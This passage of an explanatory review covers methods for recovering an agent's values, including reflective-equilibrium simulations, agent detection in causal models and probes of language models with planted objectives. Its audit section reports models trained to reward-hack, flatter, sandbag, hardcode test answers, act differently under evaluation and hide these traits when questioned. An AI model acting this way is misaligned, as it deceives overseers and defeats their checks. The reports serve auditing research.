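The agent alternates between two steps. It picks the theory that gives the highest Z with its current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest Z with that theory. It stops at a *fixed point*, where neither step changes anything. Every run ends because Z never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. A run may not end at a *global optimum*, a combination with the highest possible Z, because the agent changes only the theory or the commitments at each step.

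### The café or the library

One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples has seven sentences, which they leave as bare symbols. Suppose "comfort comes first" implies resting when tired, visiting the café, leaving the house and not visiting the library. "Learning comes first" implies leaving the house, visiting the library, taking notes and not visiting the café. The agent begins with no principles but thinks it should do all five things: rest when tired, visit the café, leave the house, visit the library and take notes. The model then goes through these steps:

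| Step | Theory | Change in commitments | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning comes first; rest when tired | None | 0.970 |
| 2 | The same | Puts learning before comfort and rejects the café | 0.987 |
| 3 | Learning comes first | None | 0.991 |
| 4 | The same | Drops resting when tired | 0.992 |

At step 1, the agent keeps "rest when tired" as a principle because the theory already fits its commitments badly. The measures use squares, so one more mismatch lowers the measured fit more when there are already several. By step 3 the fit is good, and the agent gains more from a simpler theory than it loses from a single mismatch. It ends with one principle that implies every commitment it still has and nothing else. Beisbart and colleagues call this a *full* equilibrium if it is also a global optimum, as it is here.

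But step 1 was a tie, which the model breaks at random. "Comfort comes first" together with "take notes" would have scored the same, and with that choice the agent would have ended up visiting the café and rejecting the library. Both end points are global optima, so a helper trying to act on this agent's values after reflection would have two opposite answers and no reason within the model to prefer either.

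### How often the process finds the best state

Beisbart and colleagues ran this structure from 500 random sets of commitments. In 95% of the runs, the fixed point was a global optimum, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random 500 times in their four main examples, the figures fell to 88% and 65%.

Freivogel and Cacean tested the model much more widely in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024, Introduction). They generated 200 random networks of arguments with six to nine sentences each, and combined them with random commitments and 36 sets of weights. They tried four versions of the model. The measures were either quadratic, as above, or linear, and at each step the agent either searched every possible theory or set of commitments, or changed its view of only one sentence. This gave 576,000 set-ups. Whenever there was a tie,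 they followed every branch, up to a limit of 400.

The chapters *Global Optima and Fixed Points* and *Full RE States* give these averages:

| Version | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima that some run reached | Fixed points that are full equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, full search (the original) | 76% | 49% | 9% |
| Linear, full search | 73% | 33% | 24% |
| Linear, one change at a time | 45% | 14% | 20% |
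| Quadratic, one change at a time | 33% | 27% | 5% |

The original model therefore did much worse on average than in its first demonstration. Nearly three quarters of the early runs from random commitments had ended in a full equilibrium, but here fewer than one in ten fixed points was a full equilibrium. The averages include many weightings that few people would choose, and Freivogel and Cacean report that some weightings give acceptable results. They could draw no general conclusion about any version's performance because outcomes depended so heavily on the set-up.

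The middle column gives a reason not to treat the result of a single run as the agent's values. Even with the original model, about half of the best states were not reached by any run.

Size is another obstacle. One reconstruction of a well-known philosophy paper on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences, so a full search would have to compare 3²⁵ candidates, or about 850 billion, for each revision of the commitments. Versions that change one view at a time avoid this, but they find global optima less often as the number of sentences grows. Freivogel and Cacean say in their *Summary* that their results are not a solid basis for extrapolating to larger cases, and a person's values would surely need more than 25 sentences.

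### How often different runs agree

Whether different starting points lead to the same equilibrium is a separate question from whether the process finds the best state. In simulations of the original model on 13,000 random networks, 13,621 of 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium. About 77% of those led to only one, and the rest led to more than one, as with the agent with the café and the library. When two different starting points in the same network each led to exactly one full equilibrium, they led to the same one 27% of the time.

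Reflection brought agents closer together. Only 7% of random pairs of starting points were logically compatible, compared with 31% of pairs of end points. Reflection also reduced the number of different views. In networks of seven sentences, typically about 870 of the 2,186 possible starting points led to full equilibria, and those equilibria contained only 22 different sets of commitments. Even so, in every network tested this way, each sentence was accepted in some full equilibrium and denied in another.

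A separate model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* supports the same conclusion. They guaranteed that each agent would reach an equilibrium and restricted how the agents could deliberate, but still found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

Disagreement between agents isn't necessarily an error, since two people may have different values. Different answers from the same agent are harder to justify.

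### Weights that decide the outcome

The simulation results also depend heavily on the designer's weights. In the linear versions, if account has more weight than faithfulness, every global optimum has a theory that fits the commitments perfectly, while if faithfulness has more weight, every global optimum keeps all of the agent's original commitments. Swapping weights of 0.21 for account and 0.19 for faithfulness can therefore determine whether the agent gives up any of its values during reflection.

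If faithfulness has no weight, the agent's starting point doesn't matter. In the original model, any theory with a single principle then gets a perfect score, provided that the agent accepts exactly what follows from it. "Rest when tired" would score as high as "learning comes first", because every one-principle theory has a systematicity score of 1, however little it implies.

Beisbart and colleagues say that the weights might be part of the definition of reflective equilibrium, depend on the topic, or be up to the agent. If they are up to the agent, they are at least a fact about the agent that a value-extraction procedure could try to find. A similar choice arises in Ku's program, which weighs a continuation's optimality against its likelihood.

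### Who marks the answer?

Armstrong knew the robot's weights and meta-preferences exactly, but he got the values 9.84 and 9.22 by running the synthesis. A tester who wants to score another procedure on this robot has to calculate the correct answer first, which requires a theory of how reflection should go. A procedure that uses the same theory as the tester will pass unless the code has a bug, while one that uses a different theory may fail only because the two theories disagree.

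Sometimes the agent's own rules are enough, as with the corridor agent that rejects any taste it got from advertising. But the robot has no rule for comparing a blegg on the belt with one on the floor, or for setting d, so someone has to supply those rules.

The researchers found the global optima in the equilibrium simulations by exhaustive search, which gives the simulations an apparent ground truth. The 76% measures how well the step-by-step process finds combinations with a high Z, but it can't show that a high Z makes values right. Beisbart and colleagues point out that even the aim of reflection is disputed. A run that stops short of the best state has failed if good reflection means reaching that state, but it has succeeded if good reflection means following the right steps.

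A tester could instead look for standards that don't depend on a particular theory of reflection.

One possible test is that the order of the steps shouldn't change the answer. Armstrong's robot narrowly passes with its original weights. But suppose the meta-preference about bins had a weight of 1 instead of 2, and a missing preference counts as a weight of zero. The robot's preference for the floor over the belt starts at 2 for rubes and 0 for bleggs. If the robot first makes the two types symmetric, both weights become 1, and the meta-preference about bins then reduces them to zero. In the opposite order, the weights become 1 and 0, and then 0.5 each, so the robot still prefers the floor to the belt.

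A failure like this matters because nothing in the robot's values favours either order. But passing every test for order dependence isn't enough, because a procedure that returned zero for everything would also pass. A person's values may also really depend on order, if reading one book before another would change what they came to care about.

Another candidate test is stability, which means that running the procedure on its own output should return the same output. The equilibrium model does well on this test, but the result isn't very useful. The agent that settled on the library and the agent that settled on the café each keep their choice when they start again from their new commitments, so we can't use stability to choose between them.

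The robot's values aren't stable. If we turn the result of 9.84 and 9.22 back into preferences and apply the meta-preference for symmetry again, the remaining differences are small enough for it to remove completely, and both values become 9.53. This isn't obviously a fault. The meta-preference had limited weight because the robot cared only so much about symmetry, and a second run counts the same preference twice. A tester who requires stability would be insisting on the symmetric answer, and so making a claim about how the robot should reflect.

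The remaining option is to use cases where the answer is uncontested. A robot that mispredicts its later preferences and wants to follow the real ones is a fairly good example, as is an agent whose commitments already follow from a single principle. Beisbart and colleagues rely on this standard when they argue that their model is adequate because its results match what people would expect.

One of their examples shows how quickly such cases become contestable. In terms of the café and the library, the agent begins by believing that learning comes first, but also that it should rest when tired, visit the café and leave the house. These beliefs contradict each other, since putting learning first rules out the café. The model drops "learning comes first" because "comfort comes first" explains the other three. That looks sensible if all four beliefs matter equally, but it looks like a serious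 mistake if the agent would give up a hundred cafés for the sake of learning. The model gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't record how strongly the agent holds each commitment. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and say that this information would be easy to add.

Uncontested cases can therefore expose a bad procedure, but most of them need little merging. For an agent with a real conflict, a tester could run several theories of reflection and accept any answer that at least one of them gives. For the agent that began by wanting both the café and the library, the tester would accept either answer.

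## Finding an agent and its goal in a causal model

Armstrong knew which parts of the robot were preferences because he had invented them. A procedure that extracts values from a brain has to identify which part of the causal model, if any, is an agent with beliefs and goals. In MetaEthical.AI, the implementation function does this. Other researchers have tried simpler versions of this search on systems so small that they already knew the answer.

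### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the problem as a choice between describing a system as a *device*, by its response to each input, and describing it as an *agent*, by the goal it optimises. Following Dennett, the paper points out that Newton's laws predict a falling stone's motion better than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground. A program that plays Go well is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its millions of weights.

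They give the two descriptions equal probability beforehand and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a list of possible agents, and M_d is the same average over a list of devices.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a gridworld with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent on the list wants one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it with probability 1 − ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. A device reacts only to its last move and what is directly in front of it, so there are 24 situations, each with four possible moves. If a situation has come up N times and the device made a certain move in n of them, the device mixture predicts that move next time with probability (n + 1)/(N + 4). For a device that always reacts the same way, the probability given to its actual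 move is 1/4 the first time a situation comes up, 2/5 the second time and 1/2 the third.

Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle themselves and got these results:

| Path | More probable description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
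| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is strong evidence of a goal because the balloon is hard to reach. The random path shows a weakness in the procedure, which has to choose one of the two mixtures even if neither predicts well. It chooses the device, although giving every move a probability of a quarter would have predicted the path better than either mixture did. A procedure that looks for the best decision algorithm for a brain could make the same kind of mistake by returning the best of several bad candidates. A tester should therefore include a system with no goals and check whether its best score is clearly worse than a real agent's.

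### An agent that changes its mind

In another trial, the triangle moved towards one balloon and then turned back to the green one. With four fixed goals to choose from, the odds favoured the device description by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the odds favoured the agent description by about 700 trillion to one.

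Whether the procedure finds an agent at all therefore depends on its assumptions about how agents behave. If it doesn't model temptation, it could classify Alice as a device when she sets out for the café but stops for a donut. Ku's program needs some assumptions about an agent's biases to recognise the agent, so it can't find the agent first and work out the biases afterwards.

Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version that considers every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. Because one of these devices is a program that takes a goal and plans for it, any agent can be rewritten as a device with a fixed number of extra bits, much as Mindermann and Armstrong found for degenerate planners and rewards. Penalising slow programs weakens this equivalence, but if agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, everything may start to look like an agent.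 To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals, for example by counting their length twice. A borderline system could then be an agent or a device depending on the penalty chosen. A thermostat is borderline because the rule "start heating when it's too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature".

The trials made the choice easy in other ways. The procedure had a map, considered only four goals, and was given the triangle as the system to explain. In a brain, the part that makes decisions isn't marked off from the rest. The trials also weren't full recovery tests, because an experimenter moved the triangle, which had no planner or reward inside it.

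### Agents as systems that would adapt

Behaviour is sometimes too short to show whether a system is an agent. If the corridor agent takes one step left and then stops, the agent and device descriptions both give that step a probability of a half, so the probability that it is an agent stays at 50%. Behaviour can also be useful by accident, as when a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises both objections and avoids them by defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

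To test for this, they add a *mechanism variable* to each ordinary variable in a causal model. It determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares:

- D is the mouse's choice of left or right. Its mechanism is the mouse's decision rule.
- X is where the mouse ends up. The floor is icy, so it goes where it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The mechanism of X is p.
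- U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the mechanism of U is q.

The causal arrows run from D to X to U. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the mouse goes right. The algorithm then changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's rule changes:

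| Experiment | Does the rule change? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower p to 0.25 | Yes, to left | The mouse responds to how its choice moves it |
| Lower q to 0.1 | Yes, to left | The mouse responds to where the cheese is |
| Make the cheese independent of position, then change p | No | Position matters only as a means to the cheese |
| Make position independent of the choice, then change q | No | The mouse adapts only because its choice has effects |

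Nothing in the model is downstream of U, so the mouse must care about U for its own sake. The algorithm labels U as a utility, D as a decision and X as neither.

This method suits a specification like Ku's, because anyone with a complete causal model can calculate the results of the experiments. It also separates ends from means, which is difficult to do from ordinary behaviour alone. But the graph doesn't show whether the mouse wants more or less of the thing it cares about. A mouse that hated cheese would change its rule in the same two experiments, so its behaviour would produce the same graph.

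### What the experiments assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns the correct graph under five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
2. Agents choose optimally after every change of mechanism.
3. When options are equally good, an agent breaks the tie in the same way every time.
4. Only decision rules adapt for the sake of later effects.
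5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The agent must also know about each change. If the mouse learns of a change over many trials, the experimenter has to wait until its behaviour settles.

The assumption that agents choose optimally is a serious problem for value extraction. On its starting square, the short-sighted corridor agent steps left whether the library is worth 10 or 1,000. If the model contains only that decision, the algorithm finds no link to the library and classifies it as something the agent doesn't value. Adding the agent's decisions on squares closer to the library would reveal the link. A procedure for extracting values from a brain would need to find the situations in which each value affects decisions.

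Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much of its history the experimenter includes. A thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with its design process. Likewise, the process that trains a reinforcement-learning policy is an agent, but the trained policy usually isn't once training has stopped. An experimenter who included evolution might attribute to a human reflex a goal that the person has never had.

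Two accurate causal graphs of the same system may contain different agents with different goals. In a common reinforcement learning design, a "critic" predicts the reward of each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed graph of this system contains two agents, one trying to predict accurately and the other trying to follow the predictions. A coarser graph contains one agent, which has a reason to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate. A procedure that must choose one decision algorithm for a brain must also choose a level of detail, and the values it returns may depend on that choice.

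The results may also depend on which variables the model includes. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's model, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as its utility. Kenton and colleagues also found cases that violate the first assumption. The algorithm identifies a human and a robot with the same goal as a single agent, which would be a problem for a program that has to extract one utility function per person.

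All these examples are small enough to work out by hand. The mouse's model has only six variables, including mechanisms. To test whether one variable affects another, the basic algorithm may have to try every setting of all the others. With 30 on-off variables, there are 870 ordered pairs to test and up to 268 million settings for each. Faster methods exist, but they usually need further assumptions.

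### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables. In their example, a mouse can see where the cheese is, and one modeller might call the cheese's location a mechanism while another calls it an ordinary variable. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the first modeller's version. A brain model wouldn't come with labels showing which variables are mechanisms.

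Their alternative, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. For a utility function U and a policy π, it is

MEG = max over β of E_π Σ [log π_β(D) − log(1/n)],

where π_β is the noisily optimal policy for U with rationality β, n is the number of actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is also 80%, with an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing scores −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

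A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance, but they don't do so.

When the goal is unknown, the algorithm searches for the utility function with the highest score. They tried this on a windy 4-by-10 board with a cliff, using agents that were optimal for a known reward. They also varied how many squares counted as the goal:

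| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

In the first row, the search missed the true reward, which would have scored higher. In the other rows, a false reward scored higher than the true one. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its path better than a reward for all the goal squares. MacDermott and colleagues designed MEG to measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal, and they leave identifying the goal to inverse reinforcement learning. But a specification that chose whichever goal best predicted a person's behaviour could make the same mistake. If someone always eats at the nearest café, its output might be that they value only that café.

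MEG has trouble separating means from ends too. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through some intermediate variable, MEG rates the agent as at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the outcome. Kenton and colleagues' experiments can separate the two by cutting the link between them. MEG also gives every deterministic policy the highest possible score for pursuing its own actions, so an agent with such a policy can again be described as wanting only to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness only towards variables other than the actions.

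Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason they give is that a goal can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The tester knows which of these a synthetic mouse wants. Swapping the cheese for other food can show whether a procedure gets it right, but a board with only one thing to eat can't.

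Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that two mice competing for the same cheese each have to predict the other, and that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They are more favourable to a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that separates ability from willingness. The method first uses controlled tests to measure what an agent can do, then compares the agent's behaviour with the best that these abilities allow. This could help separate a planner's limits from its goals, provided the agent was really trying in the tests.

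### A human's preferences inside an agent's network

Another approach is to look for preferences in the internal state of a trained neural network. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) trained agents to collect apples near a simulated human. If an agent took too many, the human became angry and started taking them back. The agent could scare the human off with an electric fence, but the fence cost reward at every step, so the agent did best by waiting to use it until the human was about to get angry.

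Wichers then trained a predictor to tell whether the human was content, using only 50 labelled examples. Its AUC is the probability that it rates a random state where the human is content above a random state where the human is unhappy. Random guessing gives 0.5. A predictor that used the agent's last hidden layer as input scored 0.93, and one that used the image of the environment scored 0.80. When the human's anger did not reduce the agent's reward, the predictor that used the hidden layer scored only 0.79. The agent's network therefore seems to have tracked the human's mood because the mood affected its reward.

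Wichers, Riccardo Volpato, Mislav Jurić and Arun Raja followed this up in *Extraction of human preferences* (2021). They added a second environment based on the video game Doom, where the preference was which of two characters the simulated human was attacking. Their best method added new layers to part of the agent's network and trained the result on 50 examples:

| Predictor uses | Wichers, apples | Follow-up, apples | Follow-up, Doom |
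|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's network | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| The environment alone | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The advantage nearly disappeared, mainly because the predictor that used the environment did much better than before. The team stopped the project. The two accounts differ on who switches on the fence, so the apple environments may not have been identical. In the discussion of *Extraction of human preferences*, Jurić agreed with a commenter that the preference in the gridworld was probably too easy to learn from the environment. The preference was a limit on the number of apples, and the apples were visible. In a test this simple, a procedure can succeed without getting anything useful from the agent's internal state.

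Even the original result falls short of value extraction, because the predictor needed correct labels and found the human's preferences rather than the agent's own. A person's brain also represents what other people want, so a procedure that finds a preference there still has to determine whose it is. A more direct test is to plant an objective in the network itself, as researchers have done with language models.

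### Searching a world model for a person

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes to extract a person's values from an AI system's model of the world. An "Agentometer" and a program for recognising the right person would identify that person's policy, and a "Utiliscope" would infer the utility function behind it. A utility function gets more weight if it is simple and if few random policies would score higher on it than the person's policy does.

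Suppose one random policy in a thousand would do better than the person at one goal, and one in ten at another. If the weight is inversely proportional to this fraction, the first goal gets 100 times as much weight for competence. It can be six bits more complicated and still have more weight overall. A goal that the person consistently works against gets very little weight for competence, because almost any random policy would do better at it. This excludes the reversed agent, as Ku's requirement of instrumental rationality does.

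According to the proposal, however, a search based on competence and simplicity could select chess programs, evolution or thermometers instead of people, because they may have simpler goals and pursue them better. The search would therefore depend on the program that recognises the person, and nobody yet knew how to find all the computations inside a neural network's world model. A tester of Ku's program avoids part of this difficulty by supplying each brain separately, but should also try a brain that contains a detailed model of a better planner with a simpler goal.

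*Finding Goals in the World Model* comes with an implementation of a very small example, with short lists of possible goals, policies and environments, but reports no results, so the proposal remains essentially untested. The paper suggests setting the balance between simplicity and competence by trial on simple agents with known utility functions. Ku's criteria need a similar balance, which a tester could set in the same way. But if all the test agents have short utility functions, a heavy preference for simplicity will look like a good choice, even though it could discard most of what a person values.

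## Language models trained to have a known objective

Wichers looked inside an agent's network for the preferences of a simulated human. Researchers can also plant an objective in the network itself. The largest synthetic agents in which they have done this are language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. The tester can only fine-tune a language model, meaning train it further, and then check what it learned, because it has no planner or reward table to edit.

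### Preferences for a hundred characters

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on choices generated from known numerical weights. They invented 100 characters who each shop for one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, is choosing a condo. Each character's options differ in five attributes, which for condos include floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character picks the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

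They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to find the weights that best explained these choices. With two options, this amounts to assuming the Boltzmann rule. The fitted weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations may be below 1 because the models learned slightly different weights from the planted ones, or because 50 choices are too few to estimate five weights precisely. A tester could measure the second effect by fitting the same regression to choices from a short program that follows the planted weights exactly.

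Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models to state their weights. The answers correlated at only 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights fitted to the models' choices, though the original models' guesses did much worse (0.10 and −0.01). Fine-tuning on correct answers for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family. They compared an early and a late stage in the training of a model with 32 billion parameters:

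| Correlation | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Between planted weights and weights fitted to choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Between weights fitted to choices and stated weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model had therefore learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters never learned to do the second, although their choices followed the planted weights closely. Their stated weights were negatively correlated with their choices, so a procedure that relied on those statements would do worse than guessing.

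The comparison favours methods that use choices, because the training examples were choices. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar gap without planting any preferences. In a task about hospitals, a reconstruction based on GPT-5-mini's choices agreed with 84.7% of the model's further choices, but with only 64.4% of the attributes the model named directly. In a task about drugs, the researchers removed or neutralised the evidence about one attribute at a time. Where the reconstruction and the model's statements disagreed, the reconstruction more often identified the attribute with more effect on the choices.

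Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise accurate reports without checking their content. They measured how much each part of the fine-tuned weights contributed to a model's choices and to its reports, and compared the two patterns. In 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones. A procedure that reads an agent's internal structure could use such a measure to decide how far to rely on the agent's reports.

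### Blind audits

In a blind audit, investigators try to identify a planted objective without being told what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran one on a model they had trained to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking objective, which means exploiting flaws in a reward instead of doing the intended task. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, investigators with access only to the models' inputs and outputs could not identify which models deliberately underperformed on tests.

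Four teams and one objective are too few to compare methods, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead, which let them run the same audit many times on 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a tendency to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

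They planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to fine-tune the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other was to fine-tune it on 40,000 fictional documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when questioned, using either a milder method that only showed them evasive answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. In 50 scenarios designed to elicit each behaviour, every trained model showed it more than the original model did.

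The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten predictions, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times, with these results:

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
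| Chat and many generated prompts for the model to write as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and many generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| Chat and adjustments to the network meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model wrote the inputs. When the investigator had to write them itself, the same techniques worked no better than chat alone. These techniques can bring out traces of the training data that don't appear in ordinary conversation. For example, when the model that favoured Anthropic researchers wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and discovered the behaviour in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs.

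Tools that read the network's internal activity were less successful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment. In one case, a tool gave a useful signal by detecting features related to competitive programming in a model that wrote fake solutions by hardcoding the test answers, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

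These audits require less than a value-extraction specification does. An investigator succeeds if any one of ten predictions is right, and a right answer is a short description rather than a utility function. An investigator could discover that a model favours Russia's interests without learning what it would give up for them. Some of the behaviours, such as getting more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, may be habits that serve no objective.

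### Recovering a reward used in training

Inverse reinforcement learning can produce a numerical answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model usually tries to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model. If κ is the strength of the penalty for moving away, the best policy for a given prompt is

π(o) ∝ π₀(o) exp(R(o)/κ),

where π₀(o) is the probability that the original model gives answer o. This is the Boltzmann rule with the original model's habits built in. Suppose that training raises the probability of a polite answer from 20% to 60% and lowers that of a rude one from 80% to 40%. The odds of politeness have risen sixfold, so the polite answer's reward is higher by κ ln 6, or 1.79κ. The comparison gives differences in reward for answers to the same prompt, provided that training reached the best policy. It doesn't reveal what the original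 model already favoured.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) studied two small models that had been trained to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. The method looks for a weighted sum of the language model's features that scores the trained model's non-toxic answers above the original model's toxic ones. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy.

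These figures are weaker evidence of recovery than they look because they measure agreement with the sentences' toxicity labels, not with the true reward. The inferred rewards agreed with the labels slightly better than the true reward did, so an exact copy of the true reward would have scored lower. The experimenters also chose equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences for the procedure to learn from, which required knowing in advance that toxicity was the relevant property. Joselowitz and colleagues say that someone studying an unknown model should choose prompts that capture the property of interest, but in a blind audit the investigator doesn't know what that property is.

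Several reward functions did almost equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. These can imply different choices when, for example, staying silent is worth 0 and an answer has a 10% chance of being toxic. With rewards of 1 for a clean answer and −20 for a toxic one, answering is worth −1.1, so silence is better. With rewards of 10 and −1, answering is worth 8.9, so answering is better. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because it offers several plausible interpretations to choose from. In a recovery test, however, it means that the data don't determine how the model should trade toxicity against anything else.

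In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a probability distribution over reward functions, which showed how much ambiguity remained. They compared answers from models before and after training and updated the distribution in five rounds, over which it narrowed and its predictions improved. They then used the average inferred reward to train the original model again. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxicity by producing repetitive or broken text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

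Like a regret score, this second round of training tests the inferred reward by optimising it. The narrower distribution is weaker evidence, because Chan and colleagues' observers could also grow more confident in a wrong answer. Bou and colleagues' method did less well on helpfulness, a vaguer objective than avoiding toxicity. It identified the trained model's answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and a model with eight times as many parameters hardly helped.

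*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that observing an agent doesn't change its policy. That assumption is safe for a gridworld agent, but a language model can behave differently when it detects an evaluation, in which case a limited number of tests may not be enough to identify its objective. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' planted behaviours appears only when the model believes it is generating training data for other models, so an investigator who never creates that situation won't see the behaviour.

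### Honesty, kindness and appearances

An objective can also be a balance between several values. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, borrowed a model of polite speech from psychology. A friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker chooses among eight replies, made from four descriptive words and their negations, with probability proportional to exp(αU), where

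U = ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre.

The first term measures how well the reply conveys the speaker's real opinion, and the second measures how good it makes the friend feel. The third measures how well it presents the speaker as having a certain mix of honesty and kindness. A parameter φ describes that mix and ranges from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. People who try to be both honest and kind tend to choose indirect replies such as "not amazing".

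Murthy and colleagues fitted these parameters to the replies of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They validated the fit by predicting replies they hadn't used for fitting. The mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters. Random parameters are a weak baseline, and Shah and colleagues' gridworld results showed that good predictions don't guarantee that the inferred values are correct.

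A more informative check was to tell the models which goal to pursue. Instructions to be informative raised ω_inf and φ, as expected. Instructions to make the friend feel good mainly raised ω_pre, the weight on appearances, and lowered ω_inf and φ. If the instruction is the ground truth, ω_soc should have risen most. Murthy and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of sycophancy, in which the model projects kindness without giving much weight to the friend's feelings. Either the instruction produced a different objective from the one it described, or the procedure confused two of the weights. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because nobody set the weights to known values. Murthy and colleagues suggest applying the method to models trained to be sycophantic, which would be a clearer test.

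They also followed open models through fine-tuning. Training on data that emphasised truthfulness led to a higher ω_inf than training on data that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness. They had predicted this direction, but the choice of original model seemed to affect the final weights more than the choice of data.

### Utility functions that nobody wrote in

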